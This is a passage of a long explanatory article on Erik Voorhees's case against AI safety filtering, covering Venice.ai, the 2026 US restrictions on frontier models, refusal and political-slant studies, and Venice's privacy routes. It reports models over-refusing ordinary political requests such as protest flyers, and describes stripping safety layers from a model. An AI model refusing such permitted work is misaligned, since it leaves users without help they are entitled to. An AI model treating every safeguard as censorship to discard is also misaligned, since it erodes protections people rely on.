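# Erik Voorhees's case against AI censorship and safety filtering

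## Who Voorhees is and why he wants to separate mind and state

Erik Voorhees is an American cryptocurrency entrepreneur and the chief executive of Venice.ai, a service for using AI models. He argues that neither companies nor governments should control what a person may ask an AI, and he built Venice to act on that view. He previously founded and ran ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, and campaigned for the separation of money and state, the idea that governments should have no more say over currency than over religion. Axios (2024) called him "a cypherpunk from way back", referring to a movement that has tried since the early 1990s to protect individual liberty with cryptography instead of legislation. A sympathetic libertarian portrait, The Advocates' *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind*, describes his move into AI as the same campaign, extended from finance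 to thought.

Voorhees launched Venice in May 2024 with six employees and himself as the only investor, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024). The first version offered chat and image generation and ran on an open-source model from the developer Nous. Two years later, SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reported that customers could choose among more than 200 models for text, images, video and audio. Some of those models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Venice started as an alternative to both companies.

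A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. If the developer publishes the file, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Voorhees usually calls such models "open-source". If the developer keeps the weights, the model is *closed*, and people can use it only through the developer's own service or a reseller such as Venice. *Inference*, which is what Venice sells, means running a trained model to produce an answer. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions from whoever operates the service, usually placed before the user's question. It may set the tone or list subjects to decline. A *safety filter* is any training, instruction or separate check meant to stop a model from giving certain answers, and a *refusal* is a response in which the model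 declines to answer. Voorhees calls both the filters and the refusals censorship.

Venice took its first outside investment on July 1, 2026. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reported that investors led by Dragonfly, a cryptocurrency venture firm, paid $65 million at an equity valuation of $1 billion. Venice said it had reached 3 million users in April and had turned a profit in the first quarter, and The Block put Venice's annualized revenue at more than $70 million. The investors received 8.98% of the company, 1.5 million of Venice's cryptocurrency token, VVV, and the right to buy 5 million more VVV over eight years for about $66.5 million.

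Voorhees told the Bitcourier interviewer Chris (2025), in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, that someone who stakes (locks up) 1% of all VVV, Venice's token, gets 1% of the capacity Venice offers to programmers, indefinitely, and also earns a yield. Venice spends part of its revenue buying and destroying VVV, which shrinks the supply. The company holds more than 30 million of the roughly 80 million tokens in circulation. That holding was worth more than $400 million on the day the funding was announced, based on the price of $13.80 given in The Defiant's *Venice Raises $65M Series A at $1B Valuation Led by Dragonfly*.

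Voorhees therefore profits, through both the company and the token, when people come to share his view or events seem to support it. On June 13, 2026, the morning after the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, BanklessTimes' *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026) reported VVV at $17.70, up 40% from that week's low, although the rally had started before the cutoff. His financial interest is a good reason to check what he says about his own product. It has little bearing on whether his argument about power is sound, and he was making the same argument about money long before he had an AI company. His opponents at the closed-model companies have a financial interest in the opposite view.

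### The essay and its history lesson

Voorhees launched Venice with an essay titled "The Separation of Mind and State". In the passage that Axios quoted, he complains of "weird, creepy, paternalistic censorship" in the leading AI apps and asks whether their users are talking to an AI or to a "multi-billion dollar bias simulator". The title points to a broader claim, which is historical, and which he set out step by step in the interview with Chris:

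1. Central powers have always tried to capture the systems at the foundation of society.
2. Religion, language and money are such systems. The long separation of church from state freed religion. The cypherpunks of the 1990s fought to free language by means of encryption, which lets people write to each other without a government reading along. Bitcoin's pioneers tried to free money.
3. Machine intelligence, "this new form of mind", is just as basic.
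4. Anyone who rejects a monopoly over religion, speech and money should therefore reject a monopoly over intelligence.

Voorhees's argument depends mostly on the claim that machine intelligence belongs in this group, which he supports with a point about power. Large organizations can process far more information than any individual, which gives them an advantage in almost all their dealings with the public. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, could give individuals comparable abilities. He gives the example of disputing hospital bills and handling the paperwork. If central authorities control the agents, he expects those authorities to become "even more entrenched". Teana Baker-Taylor, Venice's chief operating officer at the launch, made a similar comparison between money and mind. She told The Block that policymakers already oversee how people spend their money,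 and that thoughts and their expression should not be the next thing governments govern or companies monetize.

The argument is an appeal to consistency, so it can only persuade people who accept the earlier cases. Most democracies widely accept the separation of church and state, but the separation of money and state has much less support. Nearly every country gives its central bank the sole right to issue currency, and few voters object. Voorhees words the contrast carefully, writing that the separation of church and state "is now recognized as essential", while bitcoin's pioneers only "sought" theirs. A reader who thinks central banks do a tolerable job will see money as a foundational system that a public monopoly runs well enough, and will want to know why machine intelligence should be treated more like religion than like money.

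### Compulsion and refusal

A more serious difficulty is that the earlier campaigns opposed legal compulsion. An established church could tax nonmembers and have dissenters punished. In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and a programmer who sent it abroad without a license risked prosecution. But someone whom ChatGPT refuses to help can ask another model, and Venice's 3 million users suggest that plenty of people do. On an ordinary libertarian view, a company that declines to answer is also using its own freedom, as a bookshop does when it decides what to stock. Taken literally, a separation of mind and state would restrict the state and leave OpenAI free to refuse whatever it liked.

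Voorhees goes further and applies his rule to companies as well as governments, on the premise that large technology companies are "in bed with the government". If so, a government official may be behind a company's refusal, and a customer who switches to a competitor may face the same official's restrictions there. On the cryptocurrency podcast Unchained in 2024, he and Baker-Taylor said this could happen, for example, when a company wants to sell its models in China and so has a reason to censor them to please the Chinese government.

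"In bed with" suggests collusion, in which executives and officials want the same things and help each other get them. A weaker reading is that officials may be able to pressure the companies, even against their will, because the companies are large, few, and dependent on the government's goodwill. That reading would support the argument nearly as well. In 2024 the evidence for either reading was mostly anecdotal, but events two years later provided a better test.

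### June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The order set up a voluntary testing program for companies and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

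Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to the company statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had launched only days before. It applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

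The government cited national security but told the public little else. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless made the case for the order from an export lawyer's point of view. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. Officials may have concluded that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety filter, could give foreigners access to Fable's hacking abilities.

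On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI received clearance for a broad launch on July 8.

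Recent events support the weaker reading of Voorhees's premise. Within two weeks, and without a new law from Congress, one government held back the newest models of two leading developers. Commentators who agree on little else described the result in nearly the same words. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner (2026), who works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also wrote of de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. By early August the administration had reportedly completed the framework that the executive order called for, but it declined to publish it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the vetting "opaque, almost vibes-based".

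The episode is weak evidence of collusion, and in Anthropic's case it suggests the opposite. The company and the Department of Defense had been fighting since February over a contract for classified work, and the administration was in court trying to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk". The charge fits OpenAI somewhat better. It signed its own contract with the department a day after the government moved against Anthropic, and it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had simply taken note of what happened to a competitor that held out. That is compliance under threat, which is enough to support Voorhees's argument even if no one at OpenAI shared the government's aims.

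The orders also controlled who could use a model and when, which is not what the essay complains about. Nobody told Anthropic or OpenAI to make a model refuse a topic or lean toward an opinion. Archetype, one of the new investors in Venice, blurred this distinction in its announcement, *Self-Sovereign Intelligence* (2026), by describing the government as deciding that millions of users "shouldn't think certain thoughts". The users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because officials feared what it could do to computer networks. It is reasonable to worry that control over content will come next. Conner points to Trump's executive order against "woke AI" and finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes in what a model says as a condition of its release, though this is so far a forecast.

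Critics of the June orders generally don't share Voorhees's conclusion either. They want government control to follow rules, while he wants to put the technology where no official can reach it. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he wants Congress to put the power into law, with disclosure and court review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself thinks a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The article agrees, but objects to how arbitrarily this government acted.

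### How much of a monopoly

The other factual claim in the argument is that someone has, or will soon have, a monopoly on machine intelligence. On a simple count, nobody does. The Center for American Progress names three American developers that are clearly ahead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), three more American companies building frontier models (Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft), and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by some months. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers. In November 2026, Willison was using Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

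The events of June suggest that the number of competing companies is the wrong measure of how well customers are protected. The three leaders compete hard with one another, but all are subject to the US government. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to another American model, but the same department could have withdrawn that one the following week. A supplier under a different government, or a copy of the weights, protects the customer against this. RANE warned that the restrictions could hand foreign markets to Chinese rivals, which American orders don't bind but which must satisfy their own government.

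Voorhees is right that open weights are the better answer to this danger. Commerce could make Fable 5 unavailable in an evening because Anthropic had the only copies. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer no longer controls its weights once it has published them, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. American law may also hinder regulators. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether the weights themselves count as speech under the First Amendment.

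Venice gets only part of this protection. It resells closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and when a developer has to switch one off, Venice's customers lose it along with everyone else. The open-weight models it offers are safer because no developer can recall them, but they still need hardware to run on. Venice has leased its processors until now and will spend some of the new $65 million on its first data center, a physical site whose owner a court can order to stop running the models. Archetype wrote that "nothing in the architecture is positioned to take them away". That is true for people who have downloaded the weights and have a machine that can run them, but most of Venice's customers pay Venice to run the models for them.

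## The claim that safety filters are censorship and carry bias

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can't lose access to the model, but it may still refuse some questions, because models learn most of their refusals in training. Voorhees objects both to what the leading AI apps won't answer and to how they answer everything else. He calls the refusals "paternalistic censorship" and, in the passage that Axios quoted, adds that "it's getting worse". His phrase "multi-billion dollar bias simulator" refers to a tendency to favor one side in the answers the apps do give. On its About page, copied at *Welcome to Venice*, Venice blames both content policies and "ideological biases" for making AI less intelligent.

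Censorship and bias need different evidence. Anyone can count refusals, but measuring bias requires a standard for a balanced answer. A model may also have one fault without the other. It could answer every question but always favor the same side, or refuse every political question and favor no side.

### How developers and operators shape an answer

A developer first trains a model to predict text, and the choice of text affects what the model can later say. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's choices between alternative answers, so that it gives more of the kinds of answers they preferred. Models learn to refuse mainly at this stage. Once the model is in service, the operator can add a system prompt, and separate programs can check the user's prompt or the finished answer and block it. Developers often combine these methods. Google Cloud says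 that for images, the model itself may refuse an unsafe prompt, or a filter may block the prompt or the result.

Venice doesn't control the training data. Its Venice Uncensored model is a reworked version of Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. In a blog post quoted by 404 Media, Mistral once described community-backed development as "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records that the company gives no information about its training data, so people who use Venice Uncensored can't find out what text it was trained on.

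Venice did change the later training for this one model. According to OpenRouter's listing, *Venice*, the developer dphn.ai worked with Venice to remove "default safety and alignment layers". They started from Mistral's "Instruct" version, which Mistral had already trained to follow instructions, so the result may keep other behaviors from that training. Venice promises less for the rest of its catalog. Its help page *Why am I receiving biased responses?* defines "unbiased" as having no restrictions beyond those "inherent in the base models", and suggests that customers try another model if one refuses a request.

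Venice supplies a default system prompt that "encourages openness", which customers can add to and programmers can switch off. Even a well-meant system prompt can skew answers. In February 2025, Venice removed references to itself from the programmers' version because models had been giving answers biased toward Venice. An anonymous customer complained in *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt* that a remaining message forbids sexual content involving minors and requests that involve violence. The customer didn't post the message, so the complaint is unconfirmed.

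Venice also runs a separate check on images. Paying customers can turn it off, according to *How do I disable the Mature Filter?*. They can also use a four-digit PIN to lock "Safe Mode", which hides adult characters and screens adult images. The *Venice.ai Change Log* (2025) presents this as a parental control. It is hard to call a filter paternalistic when adult customers can switch it off, though on Venice they need a subscription to do so.

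Venice has the least control over the closed models it resells. It can change the system prompt, but OpenAI or Anthropic has already trained the model and can check prompts and answers on its own servers.

### Counting refusals

Venice has published a refusal rate for its own model. In July 2025 OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, put it at 2.2% in its announcement *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The announcement doesn't include the questions, how many there were, or which version of Claude was tested. The smallest test that would produce all three percentages has 45 questions, with 1, 32 and 29 refusals, but a test of about 90 would also fit. With 45 questions, the 95% interval for Venice's model would run from about 0.4% to 11.6%. Even the top of that range is far below the other two models' rates, so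 the retraining evidently worked on questions of this kind.

The figures don't show how much censorship a typical user of Claude or ChatGPT encounters. Few people would pay for an assistant that turned down seven requests in ten, so the test must have concentrated on questions that mainstream models tend to refuse. That is a sensible way to check whether a model no longer refuses them.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a newer, independent measurement. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. It asked them about leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Some prompts asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, some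 for a yes-or-no political opinion, and some for material about violence. The Board ran each prompt five times and sorted the 13,524 answers with an automatic classifier, which agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the request. The models refused more than 90% of the requests about violence and 41% of the requests for an opinion. For flyers and limericks they refused 14% of the time when the target was in a free country and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, gives the figure for China as 45%. The averages for flyers and limericks hide large differences between models:

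| Model | Refusals, free countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Voorhees's word "weird" fits some of these refusals. Claude declined to make a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, saying "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time the Board asked. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the Board sent its requests from Australia, where no such law applies. Calvert repeats the Board's example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China. Their flyer would be legal, but several leading models might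 not help them write it.

The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy" but couldn't determine the cause. A government may have pressured a developer, a developer may have been cautious about protesters' safety, or a model may have learned the pattern from its training data. The results are therefore not evidence of the collusion Voorhees suspects. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, both closed models from large companies, refused none of the flyers or limericks, so a large company can avoid the problem.

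His statement that censorship is "getting worse" has not held up well either. A speaker on Big Think described a test of how AI models respond to requests for controversial but legal speech. The speaker's team repeated the test after a year and found that most models had become less restrictive. The exceptions were DeepSeek and other Chinese models, especially on topics sensitive in China.

### Chinese models on American servers

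Venice offers several Chinese open-weight models, and the Board's method is close to how Venice runs them. The Board used copies of DeepSeek's models hosted mainly in the United States, turned off the hosts' additional safety filters, and told the models in a system prompt to follow the user's instructions exactly. The two DeepSeek models still refused 30% and 35% of the requests to criticize authorities in restrictive countries. These refusals came from the models' weights, since nobody in Beijing was reading the prompts or blocking the answers.

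China's rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives Chinese developers a strong reason to train such refusals into their models. The Board's figures for Taiwan fit this explanation, but the DeepSeek and Gemini labels seem to have been swapped, since the figures match the models' overall rates only if the labels are switched back. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan and about 3% of those about the other four free countries. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even wider gap, 47.5% against 7.5%, and no Chinese regulator approved Claude, so refusals that look as if a state shaped them can evidently arise without a state's orders.

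Baker-Taylor of Venice wrote in the description of a talk at Devcon, an Ethereum blockchain conference, that open-source, uncensored and decentralized AI is "impervious to political fancy and ideology". Open weights alone don't achieve this. Llama 4 Maverick, an American open-weight model, also refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries. Open weights do let outsiders retrain a model, as Venice and dphn.ai did with a Mistral model. But a customer who picks an unmodified DeepSeek model on Venice still gets DeepSeek's refusals, even though Venice promises not to add any of its own.

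### Measuring slant

Most research on slant concerns American politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), published in PLOS ONE, David Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place a person on a political spectrum. Most models scored left of center on most tests. Rozado also tested five base models, which had learned to predict text but had not gone through the later training that turns a base model into a chat model, and they did not show the same lean. The difference could mean that the later training causes the slant, but the base models often answered incoherently, and Rozado considered this part of the study inconclusive. All the models he tested are now old.

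*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, reports how more than 10,000 Americans judged written answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Written answers are closer to what people usually ask of a chatbot than questionnaire responses are. On 18 of the questions, the respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats often saw the lean too, which makes it hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. However, the study measures perception, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who disputes the facts.

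The developers then published their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. Like Voorhees, OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as a kind of bias. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and measured how often a model treated the two alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4, the only open-weight model in the comparison, came last with 66%.

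Both companies wrote their own questions and used their own models as graders, so these results deserve the same caution as Venice's refusal figures. Voorhees had good reason to complain of slant in 2024. The later tests suggest that developers can reduce it when they try, but better evidence would come from repeating an outside study like that of Westwood and his colleagues on the models of late 2026.

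The Oversight Board's opinion questions show why no test of slant can be entirely neutral. When Llama 4 Maverick gave a clear answer on whether to support a restrictive government, the answer was always no, usually citing human rights. It often recommended supporting the American, British, Chilean and Taiwanese authorities. Many people would consider this sound judgment, but a Chinese official would call it slant.

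### Does removing filters remove slant?

Removing refusals can make bias more visible. When the Board asked whether to support the Japanese government, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that the question "requires your own judgment", while Grok 4 Fast answered "No." Grok does better than Claude on a count of refusals but worse on a test of neutrality. The Board thinks developers have probably tuned some models to hold back on such questions to avoid accusations of bias. If so, some of what Voorhees calls censorship exists because people complained about bias, as he does.

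A model can partly satisfy both demands by giving each side's best case and leaving the decision to the user. The Board counted such answers as refusals because it had asked for a yes or no. A user who wants to understand a dispute would probably find them more useful than Grok's one-word answer.

Nothing in the evidence suggests that removing a model's refusals makes it balanced. The model keeps the same training data and may keep much of its later training. OpenRouter's announcement gives a refusal rate for Venice Uncensored but no measurement of slant. There is better evidence for instructing a model to be neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people saw less slant when the researchers did this. Any Venice customer can add such an instruction by editing the system prompt, which is probably more useful against slant than using the uncensored model.

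### Hartford's argument

Eric Hartford created the Dolphin family of uncensored models, which includes Venice Uncensored. He shares Voorhees's complaint about ChatGPT, saying it generally follows American popular culture and law and has "a liberal and progressive political bias". As 404 Media reported, he argues that there is no "one true correct alignment", or single right way to train a model to behave, and that even if there were, he sees no reason why it should be OpenAI's. He therefore reaches a different conclusion from Voorhees, that every group should have its own model: "Democrats deserve their model. Republicans deserve their model." He says the same of Christians, Muslims and everyone else.

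Hartford's argument about bias is stronger than Voorhees's because it doesn't require a neutral model. Voorhees writes as if removing bias would leave a neutral AI, whereas Hartford assumes that every model leans some way and asks who should choose the direction. Venice concedes on its help page that "No model is truly 'unbiased'". Hartford's plan is also practical, since Rozado shifted a model to the left or the right with modest extra training.

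Hartford and Voorhees also disagree about who should control filters. Hartford told 404 Media that he does not oppose alignment but thinks it belongs with the businesses that provide a service, so a bank or a school could restrict its own chatbot. In its description of the model in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the Dolphin team makes the related commercial argument that closed developers change system prompts and retire models as they please, which breaks the software other companies have built on them. Voorhees wants individual users to choose. When Chris asked him about unchecked misinformation, he replied "checked by whom?" and said that truth comes from "the free competition of ideas".

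Hartford's plan could weaken that competition. If Republicans and Democrats each had their own model that tended to agree with them, neither would have much reason to consult the other's. A single default model that tried to present both sides, even imperfectly, might expose people to more disagreement.

### Who decides what counts as biased

Developers mostly defend filtering on nonpolitical grounds. Google Cloud's list of prohibited uses includes child sexual abuse, violent extremism, nonconsensual intimate images and self-harm. Voorhees's suspicion is stronger for hate speech, which is also on the list, because people disagree about where it begins and someone at Google has to decide. Calling the whole list ideology, as Venice's About page nearly does, avoids arguing about each item.

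OpenAI has moved toward the critics' position on political bias. The Information reported on a policy proposal in which the company said models should be "politically unbiased by default" and users should be able to set their own preferences. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, compared AI to Spotify, where people pick the music they like, and admitted that neutrality has "a subjective nature".

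The US government has also taken up the complaint about bias. Calvert recounts that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. All but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical, Calvert points out. The proposal reflects a suspicion of AI companies that Voorhees shares, but it would have a federal agency judge which answers are distorted. Unlike the orders of June 2026, it would cover what a model says, which is much closer to what Voorhees complains about in his essay.

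Venice makes editorial choices of its own. Baker-Taylor told DL News in 2024 that the company was "just a front end" to open-source models. A year later, Voorhees told Chris that Venice "stress-tests" models for censorship and leaves some of them out. This screening is a reasonable service to customers who dislike refusals, but it doesn't protect them from bias. A model trained to spread propaganda would pass as long as it never declined a request. Venice also applies the standard less strictly than it once suggested. It now sells access to Claude, which had the highest refusal rate of the three models in the figures Venice used to promote its own.

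## The claim about surveillance and how Venice handles a prompt

Users can see when an AI refuses a question, but not what the company does with the question after answering it. Voorhees argued in 2024 and 2025 that AI companies keep every prompt indefinitely and link it to the user's name, leaving it where governments and hackers could get it. Venice's older documentation, which *Restructure docs* (Aquino, 2026) proposed to replace, also said that the companies "can (and do)" share such data with outsiders, including advertising networks and governments.

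Voorhees thinks surveillance matters more with AI than it did with social media. People who post on social media want others to see it, he said in a conversation transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026), while much of what they tell an AI is not meant for anyone else to see. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) takes the same view, describing prompts as "conversations with ourselves" and their logs as "evidentiary gold" for litigators. Voorhees's remedy is to keep no logs, on the principle that "zero knowledge is the best knowledge."

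### How long the companies keep prompts

The word "indefinitely" is wrong for most business use. Programmers reach the models through an API, a connection for software, and the companies usually delete data sent this way on a schedule. In early 2026, Aquino listed retention periods of up to 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI, 30 days at xAI, 55 at Google and 90 at the Chinese developer MiniMax. None of the four American companies trained on this data. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will keep nothing after processing a request, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse.

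Voorhees's claim is more accurate for consumer apps. ChatGPT keeps a conversation in the user's history until the user deletes it, and many people never do. In early 2025, OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

A court suspended that rule in May 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order also covered API customers who had no zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected and lost. Its duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. OpenAI later had to produce 20 million user chats in the same lawsuit, as the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts. It removed identifying details first.

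This is the best evidence for Voorhees's position. A judge can override a company's promise to delete chats, but OpenAI couldn't have produced chats it had never stored. However, the chats were sought by newspaper publishers, not by the government, which Voorhees told AlphaGrowth's audience is the most powerful adversary anyone might face. A judge could also, in principle, order a company that doesn't store prompts to start saving them if they pass through its servers in readable form. Only encryption that the company can't undo removes that possibility.

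### Contractors and lawsuits

In September 2026, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Cox had seen some of the prompts, which could include sensitive personal information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), OpenAI anonymizes the chats first but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain. The people reading the chats therefore don't normally get the account name that Voorhees worries about, though OpenAI knows which account a chat came from.

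Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The leaked documents support the claim that outsiders read chats, but the court must decide whether OpenAI misled anyone.

An earlier suit, in California, accuses OpenAI of disclosing a user's queries to Meta and Google. In August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the user had accepted terms and a privacy policy saying it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). That may be a good legal defense, but it won't reassure anyone who shares Voorhees's worry. European law may require more than a clause in the terms. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors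 are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data must inform users.

A federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of tracking users through its Gemini assistant because the plaintiffs hadn't specified what data Google accessed or what harm they might face, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The plaintiffs may file an amended complaint.

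### One medical question on three routes

Suppose a woman who takes an antidepressant learns that she is pregnant. She asks Venice whether the drug is safe and wants help with a letter to her doctor, so she types in her name and date of birth. Venice handles that text differently depending on which model she picks.

If she picks an open-weight model in the ordinary private mode, her prompt travels over an encrypted connection to Venice's relay server, or proxy, which passes it to a machine running the model. The machine receives the text without her account details or network address. Venice says the text disappears from memory once the model has answered, and her chat history stays in her browser.

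Voorhees admitted in 2024 that the processor sees the plain text of a prompt. His defense, in Axios's summary, was that the computers answering requests have no information about who is asking. That doesn't help this woman, because her name is in the letter. Venice's proxy also handles the readable text, and Venice knows her account. Voorhees told Chris that Venice knows a user's email and IP address but "doesn't know your conversation content". He was describing what Venice keeps, since its servers do receive the content.

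In the draft, Aquino calls this protection "architectural" and claims that no third party is involved, but also explains that several infrastructure companies supply the machines under agreements not to retain data. Venice's published *Privacy* page more accurately describes the mode as "contract-enforced".

The second route uses a secure enclave, protected hardware that keeps the machine's operator from reading what it processes. Ordinary encryption protects text on a disk or in transit, but Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the text is readable in memory while the model works on it. The enclave's hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. The user's software can compare that certificate with fingerprints of the published source code before it sends anything.

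Venice offers enclaves in two versions. According to Venice's *TEE E2EE Models*, a request in the simpler version still reaches Venice as plain text, so the certificate covers only the last stage of the request's path. In the end-to-end encrypted version, the woman's device encrypts the prompt, Venice relays text it can't read, and the enclave decrypts it. She can't use web search or memory in this version because both need readable text outside the enclave. Neither version covers images or video.

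On the third route she picks Claude or GPT, and Venice acts as an anonymizing proxy. It removes her account details and network address and sends the request under its own credentials, so the developer sees Venice as the customer. This does protect her, because Anthropic can't add the question to a profile of her account. But the letter contains her name, her date of birth and her doctor's name, and Venice forwards it intact. Leaving them out might not be enough, since a small town, an employer and an unusual diagnosis can also identify someone. A follow-up question usually includes the earlier conversation, because the model needs the context, so identifying details accumulate. OpenAI has the same difficulty with the chats it anonymizes for contractors.

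| Route | Who can read the text | Who knows the sender | Where the text is stored | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, private mode | Venice and, in principle, whoever runs the machine | Venice | Nowhere after the answer, by Venice's account | Venice's promise and its contracts |
| Open-weight model, enclave only | Venice and the code in the enclave | Venice | Nowhere after the answer, by Venice's account | A certificate for the enclave, a promise for Venice's servers |
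| Open-weight model, enclave with end-to-end encryption | By design, only the code in the enclave | Venice | Nowhere after the answer, by Venice's account | A certificate, if the user's software checks it |
| Closed model through the proxy | Venice and the model's developer | Venice, and the developer if the text gives it away | Often with the developer, commonly for 30 to 55 days | Promises from both companies |

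Venice keeps a record of use on every route, but the record doesn't include the text. Venice lists account identifiers, times, the model chosen, the amount of text, IP addresses and device information among the data it may process. Aquino's draft adds events such as creating a chat or changing a filter, and names an email company, Customer.io, that receives them along with the user's address. A subpoena for these records couldn't recover the woman's letter, but it might show that her account was in use at 2 a.m. and for how long.

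### Flaws in the enclaves

Voorhees said in March 2026 that Venice had always been private "but we didn't have a way to prove that". Venice had just launched its enclave modes, which its partners NEAR AI and Phala operate. He told AlphaGrowth's audience that with end-to-end encryption, "you can just trust math". AI Productivity's *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves* repeated the claim, saying it was now technically impossible for Venice to read prompts.

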